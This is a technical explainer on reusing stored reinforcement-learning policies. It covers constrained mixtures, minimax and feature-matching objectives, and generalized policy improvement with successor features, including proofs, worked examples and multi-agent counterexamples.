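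Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) prove in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* that, under mild conditions, the count is the same when the agent can mix any deterministic policies. They credit Feinberg and Rothblum with an earlier result for discounted problems. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a sharper version by Feinberg and Rothblum, in which the $m+1$ policies form a sequence and each differs from the next in exactly one state. In the example, the two policies could both play $a$ in $s_A$ and $b$ in $s_B$ and differ only at $s_0$, but stored policies may differ in more states.

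Only independent constraints count towards $m$. Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, schedule $K$ sensors with a limit on how often each one transmits and a limit on their total transmissions. $K+1$ policies are enough, although $K+1$ constraints would suggest $K+2$, because the total is the sum of the individual frequencies and any change that preserves those also preserves the total.

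We can also understand this solution by replacing the constraint with a penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 for each visit to $s_A$, source policy 1 is worth $0.6-0.1=0.5$, the same as source policy 2. They tie because every policy drawn by an optimal mixture must itself be optimal for the penalised objective, as *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves. The penalty is also the rate at which the expected return rises as the limit is loosened, so allowing 31% of episodes through $s_A$ instead of 30% would add 0.001.

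All this assumes that the limit applies to the average over episodes, as judged before the draw. Once the agent has drawn source policy 1, it is certain to pass through $s_A$. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a stricter rule, under which the limit must hold again from every situation the agent reaches. Every policy in a mixture must then be admissible on its own, and some deterministic policy is optimal. In the example, this rule excludes source policy 1, and the best return falls back to 0.5. An operator who cares about each episode separately should adopt the stricter rule and give up the extra 0.03. The linear program generally can't handle limits on the variance or the worst outcomes of an episode's return either, because a mixture's value for those quantities is not the weighted average of its sources' values.

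### A reward the agent doesn't know

Now suppose that exactly one of the routes aa and bb pays 1, and the agent must act without knowing which.

| | Return if aa pays | Return if bb pays | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source policy 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No other weights guarantee more than 0.5 under both rewards. If a fair coin decides which route is rewarded, each source earns 0.5 on average, and so does every mixture. A mixture that guaranteed more than 0.5 would also earn more than 0.5 on average, which is impossible.

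Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that an argument of this kind is always available. For a finite list of possible rewards, let $J_r(\pi_i)$ be source $i$'s return under reward $r$, and let $q_r$ be the probability that an opponent chooses $r$. Then

$$\max_\alpha\min_r\sum_i\alpha_iJ_r(\pi_i)=\min_q\max_i\sum_rq_r\,J_r(\pi_i).$$

The left side is what the best mixture guarantees, and the right side is what the best single source earns against the opponent's most damaging random choice of reward. The agent can find the mixture's weights with another linear program, which maximises a number $t$ subject to $\sum_i\alpha_iJ_r(\pi_i)\ge t$ for every $r$. Dropping sources one at a time, as before, shows that the mixture needs no more sources than there are possible rewards.

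The guarantee holds only if the reward does not depend on which source the agent draws. An opponent who could see the draw would put the reward on the other route, and the agent would receive 0. The 0.5 is an average over draws, since any one episode yields either 0 or 1. If the first episode reveals which route is rewarded and the reward then stays fixed, the agent should stop mixing.

Syed and Schapire handle a continuous range of rewards, $r=\phi\cdot w$, in which the $k$ weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A mixture's return is linear in $w$, so its lowest return over this range occurs when one feature has all the weight, and the agent only needs to consider $k$ rewards. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it trains an optimal policy for the current weights, then lowers each feature's weight, more sharply if the policy collected more of that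 feature. This pushes the next policy towards features that the earlier ones neglected. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns an even mixture of all the policies.

The number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy grows only with $\ln k$, but the constants are large. With exact training, ten features and an allowed error of 0.1 in expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the bound is about 9,300 rounds, and each round requires training a new policy. An agent with a fixed library can run the same procedure by selecting the best stored source in each round, which only requires comparing $n$ numbers. The result approaches the best guarantee available from the library.

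### Building a set of policies for the worst-case reward

Zahavy and colleagues ask which policies an agent should learn in advance if it will see the reward before it acts. They give policy $i$ a vector $\psi^i$, its successor features averaged over starting states and multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Reward weights can be any vector of length at most 1, and the agent follows the best policy for whichever $w$ arrives. The value of a set of policies is its worst case,

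$$\min_{\lVert w\rVert_2\le1}\ \max_i\ \psi^i\cdot w.$$

Their algorithm builds the set one policy at a time:

1. Train a first policy on random reward weights.
2. Find the weights $\bar w$ on which the current set does worst, which is a convex optimisation problem.
3. Train an optimal policy for $\bar w$.
4. If the new policy beats the current set on $\bar w$, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

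Each added policy provably makes the worst case strictly better. To save memory, the agent can discard any policy that doesn't tie for best on $\bar w$ without lowering the guarantee.

When the algorithm stops, even an optimal policy for $\bar w$ earns no more on $\bar w$ than the set already guarantees. No larger set can then have a better worst case, because no set can earn more than that on $\bar w$. This conclusion is stronger than the one the paper draws from the stopping rule, and it assumes that training in step 3 finds an optimal policy.

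In the two-step example, let the features be the shares of steps on which the agent plays $a$ and $b$, so the sources have vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With source policy 1 alone, the worst reward gives $a$ a weight of $-1$, for a value of $-1$. With both sources, the worst reward gives each action a weight of $-1/\sqrt2$, for a value of about $-0.71$. No set of policies could improve on this, because the shares add up to 1 and every policy therefore has a value of $-1/\sqrt2$ under those weights. By the same argument, with $k$ features that add up to 1, the worst-case value is at most $-1/\sqrt k$.

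Because the unit ball is convex, the minimax theorem implies that an agent that sees the reward before choosing a source policy has the same worst case as one that uses the best mixture without seeing the reward. This worst case is minus the length of the shortest vector in the convex hull of the $\psi^i$. Here that vector is $(0.5,0.5)$, from the even mixture, and its length is again about 0.71. Seeing the reward helps when the reward is less adverse. For example, if $w=(1,0)$, the agent that sees it follows source policy 1 and earns 1, while the even mixture earns 0.5.

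Zahavy and colleagues (2021) tested the sets of policies on 500 randomly drawn rewards in a small grid world. Their algorithm reached an average value of 0.1 with four policies. Two simpler methods needed more policies to reach that value: choosing training rewards one feature at a time took seven, and choosing them at random took nine. The team found their algorithm's advantage in average value a little surprising, because it optimises the worst case.

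### Concave objectives

If the objective $f(d)$ is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure, its maximum over the source hull may lie away from the corners, where no single source can reach it. Entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its time, is a standard example:

$$H(d)=-\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\log_2d(s,a).$$

Each source in the two-step example divides its steps equally between two state-action pairs, so its entropy is 1 bit. The even mixture spends a quarter of its steps on each of four pairs, so its entropy is 2 bits. A policy that averages the sources' action probabilities visits all six pairs and has an entropy of 2.5 bits, which is higher than any mixture of these two sources can reach.

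Closeness to a reference occupancy $d_{\text{ref}}$ is another concave objective, $f(d)=-\lVert d-d_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2$. If the reference comes from an agent that takes aa in 30% of episodes and bb in the rest, the 0.3/0.7 mixture matches it exactly and neither source does. Keeping the largest of several expected losses small is a similar problem, since that maximum is a convex function of the occupancy measure. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) treat protection against several loss functions this way in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*.

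Convex reinforcement learning solves such problems through a series of ordinary ones. As Mutný and colleagues describe it, the method takes the gradient of the objective at the current occupancy, uses it as a reward function, and adds an optimal policy for that reward to the mixture. With a fixed library, the step becomes

$$i_t=\arg\max_i\ \nabla f(d^{\alpha_t})\cdot d^{\pi_i},\qquad \alpha_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t)\,\alpha_t+\eta_t\,e_{i_t},$$

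where $\eta_t$ is a step size and $e_{i}$ puts all the weight on source $i$. For entropy, the gradient is largest on the pairs that the current mixture visits least, so the procedure favours sources that go there. At the optimum, all sources in the mixture tie under the gradient reward, much as they tie under the penalised reward in a constrained problem.

The objective here depends on the expected occupancy, so the even mixture's entropy of 2 bits describes occupancy over many episodes. In any single episode, the agent follows one source and the entropy is 1 bit. Mixing whole policies is therefore unsuitable if the agent needs to spread its time within one episode.

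### Feature matching

When no one can write down the reward, apprenticeship learning uses closeness to a reference instead. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which people can do well without being able to say how they trade off speed, distance and lane changes. The method uses observations of an expert and assumes that the true reward is $\phi\cdot w^*$, where the features $\phi$ are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $w^*$ are unknown and have absolute values that add up to at most 1.

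The feature expectations of a policy, $\mu(\pi)$, are its successor features averaged over starting states and first actions. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's. The aim is a mixture whose feature expectations $\mu$ satisfy $\lVert\mu-\mu_E\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$. For any admissible weights $w$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|w\cdot\mu-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu-\mu_E\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

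The second step holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which here is at most 1. The argument doesn't depend on $w^*$, so the same mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert for every admissible reward. If the weights could have length up to $B$, the bound would be $B\varepsilon$.

Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm, the projection method, keeps a current point $\bar\mu$ that some mixture of its policies achieves:

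1. Start with any policy and set $\bar\mu$ to its feature expectations.
2. Set $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$, which rewards the features that the mixture has too little of and penalises those it has too much of.
3. Train an optimal policy for $w$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu'$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu'$, and update the mixture weights to match.
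5. Stop if $\bar\mu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$. Otherwise return to step 2.

They prove that the number of rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

Zahavy and colleagues identify the method as a form of the gradient procedure for concave objectives. They cite a variant that can also move away from poor policies and whose number of rounds grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

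Suppose the features count the actions $a$ and $b$, and an expert plays aa in 30% of episodes and bb in 70%. Then $\mu_E=(0.6,1.4)$. Starting from source policy 1, with $\bar\mu=(2,0)$, step 2 gives $w=(-1.4,1.4)$. The optimal policy for this $w$ always plays $b$, so $\mu'=(0,2)$. The line between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu'$ passes through $\mu_E$, so the method finishes after one round with weights 0.3 and 0.7.

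An expert who took ab in 60% of episodes and bb in 40% would produce the same $\mu_E$ and therefore the same mixture, but the expert and the mixture behave differently. Under a reward of 1 for playing $b$ in $s_A$, this expert earns 0.6 and the mixture earns 0. The guarantee doesn't cover that reward because no weighted sum of the two counts can express it. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features only approximate the reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error.

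The final mixture can contain far fewer policies than the number of training rounds. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in $k$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $k+1$ points in the set. The proof is the elimination argument used for constraints, with $k$ feature totals in place of $m$ costs. An agent with 15 features therefore needs at most 16 policies in its mixture, however many it trained.

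With a fixed library, the agent skips the training and finds the weights that bring $\sum_i\alpha_i\mu(\pi_i)$ closest to $\mu_E$. If $\mu_E$ lies outside the convex hull of the stored policies' feature expectations, the remaining distance replaces $\varepsilon$ in the guarantee.

Anyone who later learns the reward, or can judge the policies by watching them, has no reason to keep the mixture. Its return is an average of its policies' returns, so at least one of them earns as much as the mixture. In their 2004 driving simulation, Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles, ran 30 rounds and picked one policy by inspection. For the style that avoided collisions, the expert spent 60% of the time in the right-hand of three lanes, and so did the chosen policy.

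Matching also has a cost, as Syed and Schapire observe: the agent does almost as well as the expert and almost as badly. They instead choose the mixture that maximises the worst-case advantage over the expert,

$$v^*=\max_\alpha\ \min_w\ w\cdot(\mu_\alpha-\mu_E),$$

where $\mu_\alpha$ is the mixture's feature expectations and the weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer must know in advance which features are good and which are bad, but the agent may then outperform a careless expert. If the mixture can draw on every deterministic policy, $v^*$ can't be negative. By the minimax theorem, the opponent could equally well choose $w$ first, and some deterministic policy is optimal for that $w$, so it does at least as well as the expert.

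A fixed library does not provide this protection. Suppose the two-step example has one feature per state-action pair and the expert always takes $ab$. The opponent then puts all the weight on the feature for playing $b$ in $s_A$. The expert earns 1 and every mixture of the two sources earns 0, so $v^*=-1$.

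## Choosing among source policies state by state

A mixture of the two sources in the two-step example cannot follow route ab, because it follows one source for the whole episode. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) instead chooses an action separately in each state. It compares the total target reward expected from taking each possible action and then following each source policy, and takes the action with the highest value.

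### The procedure

Before the target arrives, the agent learns and stores the successor features $\psi^{\pi_i}$ of every source. Once it has the target weights $w_T$, it does the following in each state $s$:

1. For every source $i$ and action $a$, compute $Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_T$.
2. For every action, keep the highest of these values, $Q_{\max}(s,a)=\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$.
3. Take the action with the highest $Q_{\max}(s,a)$, then start again from step 1 in the next state.

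In one line,

$$\pi_{\text{GPI}}(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w_T .$$

Barreto and colleagues simulated a robot arm using 4 source policies, 9 actions and 12 features, so each decision took $n\times|A|\times k = 432$ multiplications, regardless of the number of states. If neural networks produce the successor features, running them takes far more computation than the multiplications. Step 3 also requires a finite list of actions, which is why each of the arm's two motors had only three torque settings.

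*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the rule works with action values obtained by any method. Successor features only reduce the computation needed to get those values for a new reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) uses the source rewards themselves as features. The successor features of a source policy are then its ordinary action values on each source reward, and the target reward is a weighted sum of the source rewards. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a finite set of possible feature vectors and keeps a separate prediction for each one. The action value is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by the reward for its feature vector, so the target reward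 can be any function of the features, not only a weighted sum.

### Leaving the source hull

On the earlier target, which gives reward 1 for playing $b$ in $s_A$ and 0 otherwise, both sources and all their mixtures earn 0, but GPI earns 1, the most that any policy can earn. With one-hot features, source policy 2's successor features for playing $a$ at the start are $(1,0,0,1,0,0)$, since that action leads to $s_A$, where the policy plays $b$. Their dot product with the target weights is 1. The other three values at $s_0$ are 0, so the GPI agent plays $a$. In $s_A$ it plays $b$, because $b$ has value 1 there and $a$ has value 0. The occupancy measure of this route, ab, lies outside the source hull.

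GPI can also take actions that no source policy would take in the current state, because step 3 considers every action. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) observes that GPI can in principle produce many more policies than an agent that runs its stored policies one after another.

GPI's choice in the example depended on source policy 2's value for playing $a$ at the start, but source policy 2 never plays $a$ there and never visits $s_A$. An agent that learned its successor features only from episodes of source policy 2 would have no data for that entry, and the stored number would be whatever the table or network happened to contain. The training data must therefore include actions that the source policy avoids. The source policy must also act sensibly in states it doesn't normally reach. If training had left source policy 2 playing $a$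 in $s_A$, an accurate value would have been 0 and GPI would have had no reason to go there.

GPI's result also depends on the features. If they only count $a$'s and $b$'s, the least-squares fit to this target assigns a weight of 1/3 to $b$ and 0 to $a$. Playing $b$ twice then has the highest estimated value, 2/3, so GPI follows route bb and earns 0.

### Proof that GPI is at least as good as every source

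The proof uses the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$, which turns one table of action values into another:

$$(T^\pi Q)(s,a)=r_T(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

The operator $T^\pi$ takes one real step and uses the table $Q$ for the value of the rest. The proof needs two of its properties. First, it is monotone, meaning that if no entry of $Q$ is larger than the matching entry of $Q'$, the same holds after applying $T^\pi$ to both, because the operator only averages entries with non-negative weights. Second, applying it repeatedly to any starting table converges to $Q^\pi$, because each application multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

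Let $\pi$ be the GPI policy. Barreto and colleagues prove the result as follows, for exact values.

**One step.** Apply $T^\pi$ to $Q_{\max}$. Since $\pi$ picks the action that maximises $Q_{\max}$ in the next state,

$$(T^\pi Q_{\max})(s,a)=r_T(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b).$$

The maximum over $b$ is at least the value of the action that source $i$ would take, and $Q_{\max}$ is at least $Q^{\pi_i}$, so

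$$(T^\pi Q_{\max})(s,a)\ \ge\ r_T(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))=Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

The equality is the ordinary Bellman equation for source $i$. This holds for every source, hence $T^\pi Q_{\max}\ge Q_{\max}$.

**All steps.** By monotonicity, applying $T^\pi$ to both sides preserves the inequality, so

$$Q_{\max}\le T^\pi Q_{\max}\le (T^\pi)^2Q_{\max}\le\dots\ \longrightarrow\ Q^\pi .$$

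The value of following $\pi$ from $s$ is $Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$. By the chain above, this is at least $Q_{\max}(s,\pi(s))$, which is the maximum of $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ over actions $a$. No source policy has a value from $s$ above this maximum. The GPI policy is therefore at least as good as every source policy from every state, even when the best source differs from state to state.

The argument also works without discounting in episodes of fixed length, because the chain reaches $Q^\pi$ after one application per step.

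If no single source has the highest value everywhere, GPI improves on all of them, according to Barreto and colleagues. This means each source is strictly worse than GPI from at least one state. The agent may rarely visit that state, so the gain from the usual starting state may be small or zero. When one source has the highest value everywhere, GPI reduces to Bellman's classic policy improvement applied to that source. This happened in the two-step example, where source policy 1 could have been left out.

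### Errors in the stored values

Suppose every stored value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. An action whose value is $\varepsilon$ too high can then beat one whose value is $\varepsilon$ too low, so a single decision may give up as much as $2\varepsilon$. Discounted and added over all future decisions, the losses come to at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the theorem becomes

$$Q^\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

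The allowance is $20\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $200\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Choosing one source for the whole episode, by contrast, costs at most $2\varepsilon$.

Taking a maximum makes estimation errors more harmful because it favours estimates that are too high. Suppose the target reward is 1 for $b$ in $s_B$ and 0 otherwise, so source policy 2 gets 1. If a network wrongly estimates source policy 2's value for playing $a$ at the start as 1.2, GPI plays $a$ and gets 0. Adding sources creates more chances for such an error. The agent in Barreto and colleagues' experiments keeps updating the successor features of whichever source has the highest estimate, so an overestimate doesn't last. An agent that can't learn during deployment can't correct overestimates this way.

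### One source after the next action

Each of GPI's values is the return the agent would get if it took a given action now and then followed one source policy to the end. These values ignore the fact that the agent chooses again at the next state, so it may miss a good route that requires more than one switch. Brantley and colleagues describe this limitation in dynamic-programming terms, saying that GPI evaluates a list of policies but doesn't back up values across them.

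This does no harm in the two-step example, because only one choice remains after the first action and the two sources cover both options between them. With three steps, it can. Suppose the agent chooses $a$ or $b$ three times, with a separate state for each sequence of earlier choices and the same two sources. At the start, GPI can evaluate only four of the eight routes: aaa, abb, baa and bbb. Suppose also that aba gives a reward of 10, bbb gives 1 and the rest give nothing. The best value GPI finds after playing $a$ is 0, and after playing $b$ it is 1. The agent therefore plays $b$, which rules out aba, and receives 1. It would do the same however large the reward for aba was.

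In the same game, adding a source policy can make GPI worse, even with exact values. Suppose the reward is 10 for bba, 2 for abb, 1 for baa and 0 for the rest. The table gives the values at the start.

| Stored sources | Best value after $a$ | Best value after $b$ | Route taken | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy 1 only | 0 | 1 | bba | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | abb | 2 |

With source policy 1 alone, the agent plays $b$ to seek a reward of 1, then finds the reward of 10 from the next state. With source policy 2 added, the agent goes to the other side for a reward of 2 instead. The theorem still holds, because each source earns 0 when followed from the start. But Barreto and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that GPI does at least as well as it would with any subset of its sources, which would meet their definition of successful transfer. The example contradicts this conclusion,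 because adding sources can lower the actual return even though it raises the guaranteed minimum.

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines the GPI policy using both the stored set of policies and the target weights, and the choice of that set largely determines how serious these failures are.

### Looking several steps ahead

One remedy is to search a few steps ahead and apply the stored values only where the search ends. Alegre and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023 under the name multi-step GPI. Start from $Q_0=Q_{\max}$ and define

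$$Q_h(s,a)=r_T(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_b Q_{h-1}(s',b).$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $Q_h$. With $h=0$ this is ordinary GPI. With $h=1$ the agent considers every pair of actions before assuming that one source policy takes over. In the three-step game, this is enough to find aba, where the agent plays $a$, then $b$, and then lets source policy 1 play $a$.

The guarantee follows from the earlier proof. Its first step showed that $Q_1\ge Q_0$, and monotonicity extends this to $Q_0\le Q_1\le Q_2\le\dots$, with the optimal values $Q^*$ as the limit. The policy $\pi_h$ that acts on $Q_h$ earns at least $Q_h$, by the same chain of inequalities as before. Each extra step of search also shrinks the largest possible gap by a factor of $\gamma$, so

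$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^{\pi_h}(s,a)\ \le\ \gamma^h\max_{s',a'}\big[Q^*(s',a')-Q_{\max}(s',a')\big].$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, a seven-step search cuts this bound by more than half, and a 22-step search cuts it to less than a tenth of its original value. The bound only limits the loss, so a deeper search can still do worse than a shallower one on a particular target. Searching deeper also reduces the effect of errors in the stored values, and the earlier allowance for them becomes $2\gamma^h\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

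Multi-step GPI needs a model of the dynamics, which ordinary GPI does not. If each action leads to one definite state, a search of depth $h$ ends in $|A|^h$ states and evaluates every source in each of them. With four actions and three steps, that is 64 states per decision, and random transitions multiply that number. If the model is learned, its errors build up with each imagined step, so beyond some depth they outweigh the gain. Multi-step GPI is also a form of planning, which Di Ventura and colleagues' strict definition of zero-shot transfer rules out.

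### Experiments

The first tests of GPI, by Barreto and colleagues, used a simulated space of four rooms containing 12 objects in three classes. The agent had to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, giving 250 tasks in all. Averaged over 30 runs, an agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the return of a method that reuses whole policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

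The agent kept learning within each task, so these figures combine the effects of transfer and new training. A further comparison, with GPI switched off, separates these effects. The agent still started ahead of the policy-reuse method, but both eventually reached the same level. With GPI on, the agent stayed ahead throughout.

The agent trained on only four of the robot arm's 12 target positions. Its performance on the other eight also improved, although it had no policy for any of them. The features were the distances to all 12 positions, so each test reward was one of the features and the agent did not have to approximate it.

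In 2018 Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional room that the agent saw only as $84\times84$ images from its own viewpoint. Four types of object carried different rewards, and an episode lasted one minute. After training on tasks with only positive rewards, the agent faced nine new tasks, some with negative rewards. One version learned only the new reward weights, by regression, and performed well almost immediately. A second version also trained a policy for the new task. This extra policy made virtually no difference over ten runs when all rewards were positive, but it eventually outperformed the stored policies when some were negative.

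The 2018 paper also describes a library on which GPI would fail. If every source task had only negative rewards, the best policy in each would be to stand still. The features could perfectly represent a target task with positive rewards, but each stored value would be calculated for an agent that takes one step and then stops. An agent using GPI would therefore collect an object only if the object were one step away.

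More recent figures come from a grid world with two agents, which Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, use to compare several ways of combining policies. In one of them, a single controller applies GPI to the pair's joint actions, so the ordinary theorem applies. The grid has $5\times5$ cells, an episode lasts 40 steps, and the library holds four joint policies. When the two agents' best regions were far apart and collisions never occurred, the results were:

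| Method | Team return |
|---|---|
| Replay the best stored joint policy in each state | 23.42 |
| GPI with one controller | 23.74 |
| Policy trained for the task | 38.69 |

GPI gained very little here. A likely reason is that GPI computes its values as if both agents will follow the same stored joint policy after the next step, while this task requires each agent to follow a different one. When each agent applied GPI to its own part of the library, the team earned 38.73.

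In another task, the agents competed for the same region, and the target included a collision penalty that the features left out. When agents heading for the same cell always collided, GPI earned 28.62, while the best stored policy earned 31.24. The guarantee did not apply because the predicted values ignored the penalty.

### Agents that choose separately

A single controller has to compare every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions. Zhao and Li prove that the guarantee no longer holds if each agent instead applies GPI to its own actions, as three earlier papers they list do. An agent's stored values were measured with its teammates following a particular stored policy, and the agent's environment changes once the teammates also choose for themselves.

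Their counterexample has two agents and two steps. Each agent chooses action 0 or 1 at each step and receives a reward that depends only on its own action and the current state. If the first choices match, the team moves to state M, and otherwise to state D. With the feature values converted to rewards, the task is:

| State | Agent 1: action 0 | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 2: action 0 | Agent 2: action 1 |
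|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| M (choices matched) | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| D (choices differed) | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best stored policy, agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays 1, which leads to D, and then both play 0. The team earns $33+94+101+59=287$.

Now let each agent choose alone at the start:

- Agent 1 expects its teammate to play 1. Playing 0 then leads to D and is worth $33+101=134$, while playing 1 leads to M and is worth $48+36=84$. It plays 0.
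- Agent 2 expects its teammate to play 0. Playing 0 then leads to M and is worth $56+119=175$, while playing 1 leads to D and is worth $94+59=153$. It plays 0.

Both agents have played 0, so the team is in M, where agent 1 can get at most 60 instead of the 101 it expected. The total is $33+56+60+119=268$, 19 less than the stored policy earns. A single controller using the same stored values would have both agents play 1 at the start and would earn 321, the best possible total.

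The library in the paper contains two policies, worth 287 and 213, so 268 is below the better one but not below both, despite the paper's wording. If the library contained only the policy worth 287, each agent would make the same choices, and the result would be worse than everything stored.

Agents can safely choose source policies separately when each agent's transitions, rewards and stored policies depend only on its own state and actions. Each agent then faces its own MDP, so the single-agent theorem applies to each, and adding up the values gives the guarantee for the team. Separable rewards alone are not enough, as the counterexample shows, because the agents can still jointly determine the next state.

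For teams whose members affect one another, Zhao and Li recommend what they call synchronized composition. In each state, the whole team takes the joint action of whichever stored joint policy has the highest value there. The proof is nearly the same as for GPI and holds for any dynamics. The agents must share the state and agree on the choice, and they can't follow different stored policies in the same state. In the grid world with separate regions, that restriction accounts for the gap between 23.42 and 38.73.

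The paper calls this rule unconditionally safe, but the proof requires the stored values to be correct for the target. In the task with the contested region, adding one more joint policy to the library reduced the team's return from 31.24 to 7.08 when collisions were certain. The new policy sent both agents to the same place, and its predicted value left out the penalty, so the team kept selecting it.

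The missing penalty also makes the experimental evidence against separate choices harder to interpret. As the chance of a collision rose from 0 to 1, the return from separate choices fell from 38.77 to 7.07 for two agents, and reached −37.00 for five. But replaying the joint policy that sends both agents to the contested place, without any separate choices, earns 7.08. Most of the fall could therefore come from the omitted penalty rather than from outdated assumptions about teammates. The two-step counterexample is clearer evidence because its features capture the whole reward.

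MA-USFA, the paper's own method, replaces the fixed rule with a trained one. Each agent's successor features take the teammates' reward weights as an extra input, and a second network selects which stored policy each agent should follow. With two agents, the method needed 9,000 training episodes before deployment, while training a policy for a single target took 4,000, so it saves training only when there are three or more targets. Its average reward over eight grid-world tasks was 34.70, slightly higher than the 34.46 of policies trained for each task.

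The trained rule has no proven minimum performance. When agents heading for the same cell collided half the time, MA-USFA earned 30.94 in one set of results and 28.34 in another, with the same four stored policies. Synchronized composition earned 31.27 in both.

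## How far the reward may shift before the guarantee fails

GPI does at least as well on the target as every source policy, but it may still do badly if all the source policies do. Any bound on how far it falls short of the optimal target policy must depend on how the target reward relates to the source rewards. The simplest measure of this is the largest difference between the target reward and a source reward at any state-action pair.

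### The standard bound

Let $V_j^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under source reward $r_j$, and $V_T^\pi(s)$ its expected return under the target reward. The size of the reward shift from source $j$ is

$$\delta_j=\lVert r_T-r_j\rVert_\infty=\max_{s,a}|r_T(s,a)-r_j(s,a)|.$$

If a policy stays the same and only the reward changes, each step's reward moves by at most $\delta_j$. The policy's value therefore moves by at most $\delta_j(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\delta_j/(1-\gamma)$.

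Now let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the target. The loss from following source $j$ instead splits into three parts:

$$V_T^{\pi^*}-V_T^{\pi_j}=\big(V_T^{\pi^*}-V_j^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(V_j^{\pi^*}-V_j^{\pi_j}\big)+\big(V_j^{\pi_j}-V_T^{\pi_j}\big).$$

The first and third parts each compare one policy under two rewards, so each is at most $\delta_j/(1-\gamma)$. The middle part can't be positive, because $\pi_j$ is optimal for $r_j$. The loss is therefore at most $2\delta_j/(1-\gamma)$. This holds for every source, and GPI does at least as well as each of them, so

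$$V_T^{\pi^*}-V_T^{\text{GPI}}\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j\lVert r_T-r_j\rVert_\infty .$$

Barreto and colleagues reach this bound by a slightly longer route and add $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for stored values that are off by up to $\varepsilon$. If all the rewards have the form $\phi\cdot w$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift at any pair to $\phi_{\max}\lVert w_T-w_j\rVert$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The bound becomes

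$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j\lVert w_T-w_j\rVert .$$

With a reward shift of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.2 at $\gamma=0.9$ and up to 2 at $\gamma=0.99$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if some source reward is within 1/2 of the target at every state-action pair. A larger shift at one pair makes that source useless for the bound, even if no sensible policy visits that pair.

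The derivation uses only one source policy. GPI enters only in the last step, which relies on it performing at least as well as that source. An agent that follows the source with the nearest reward for the whole episode therefore has the same guarantee, so the bound doesn't reflect any benefit from combining policies. The source with the nearest reward may not even be the one that performs best on the target.

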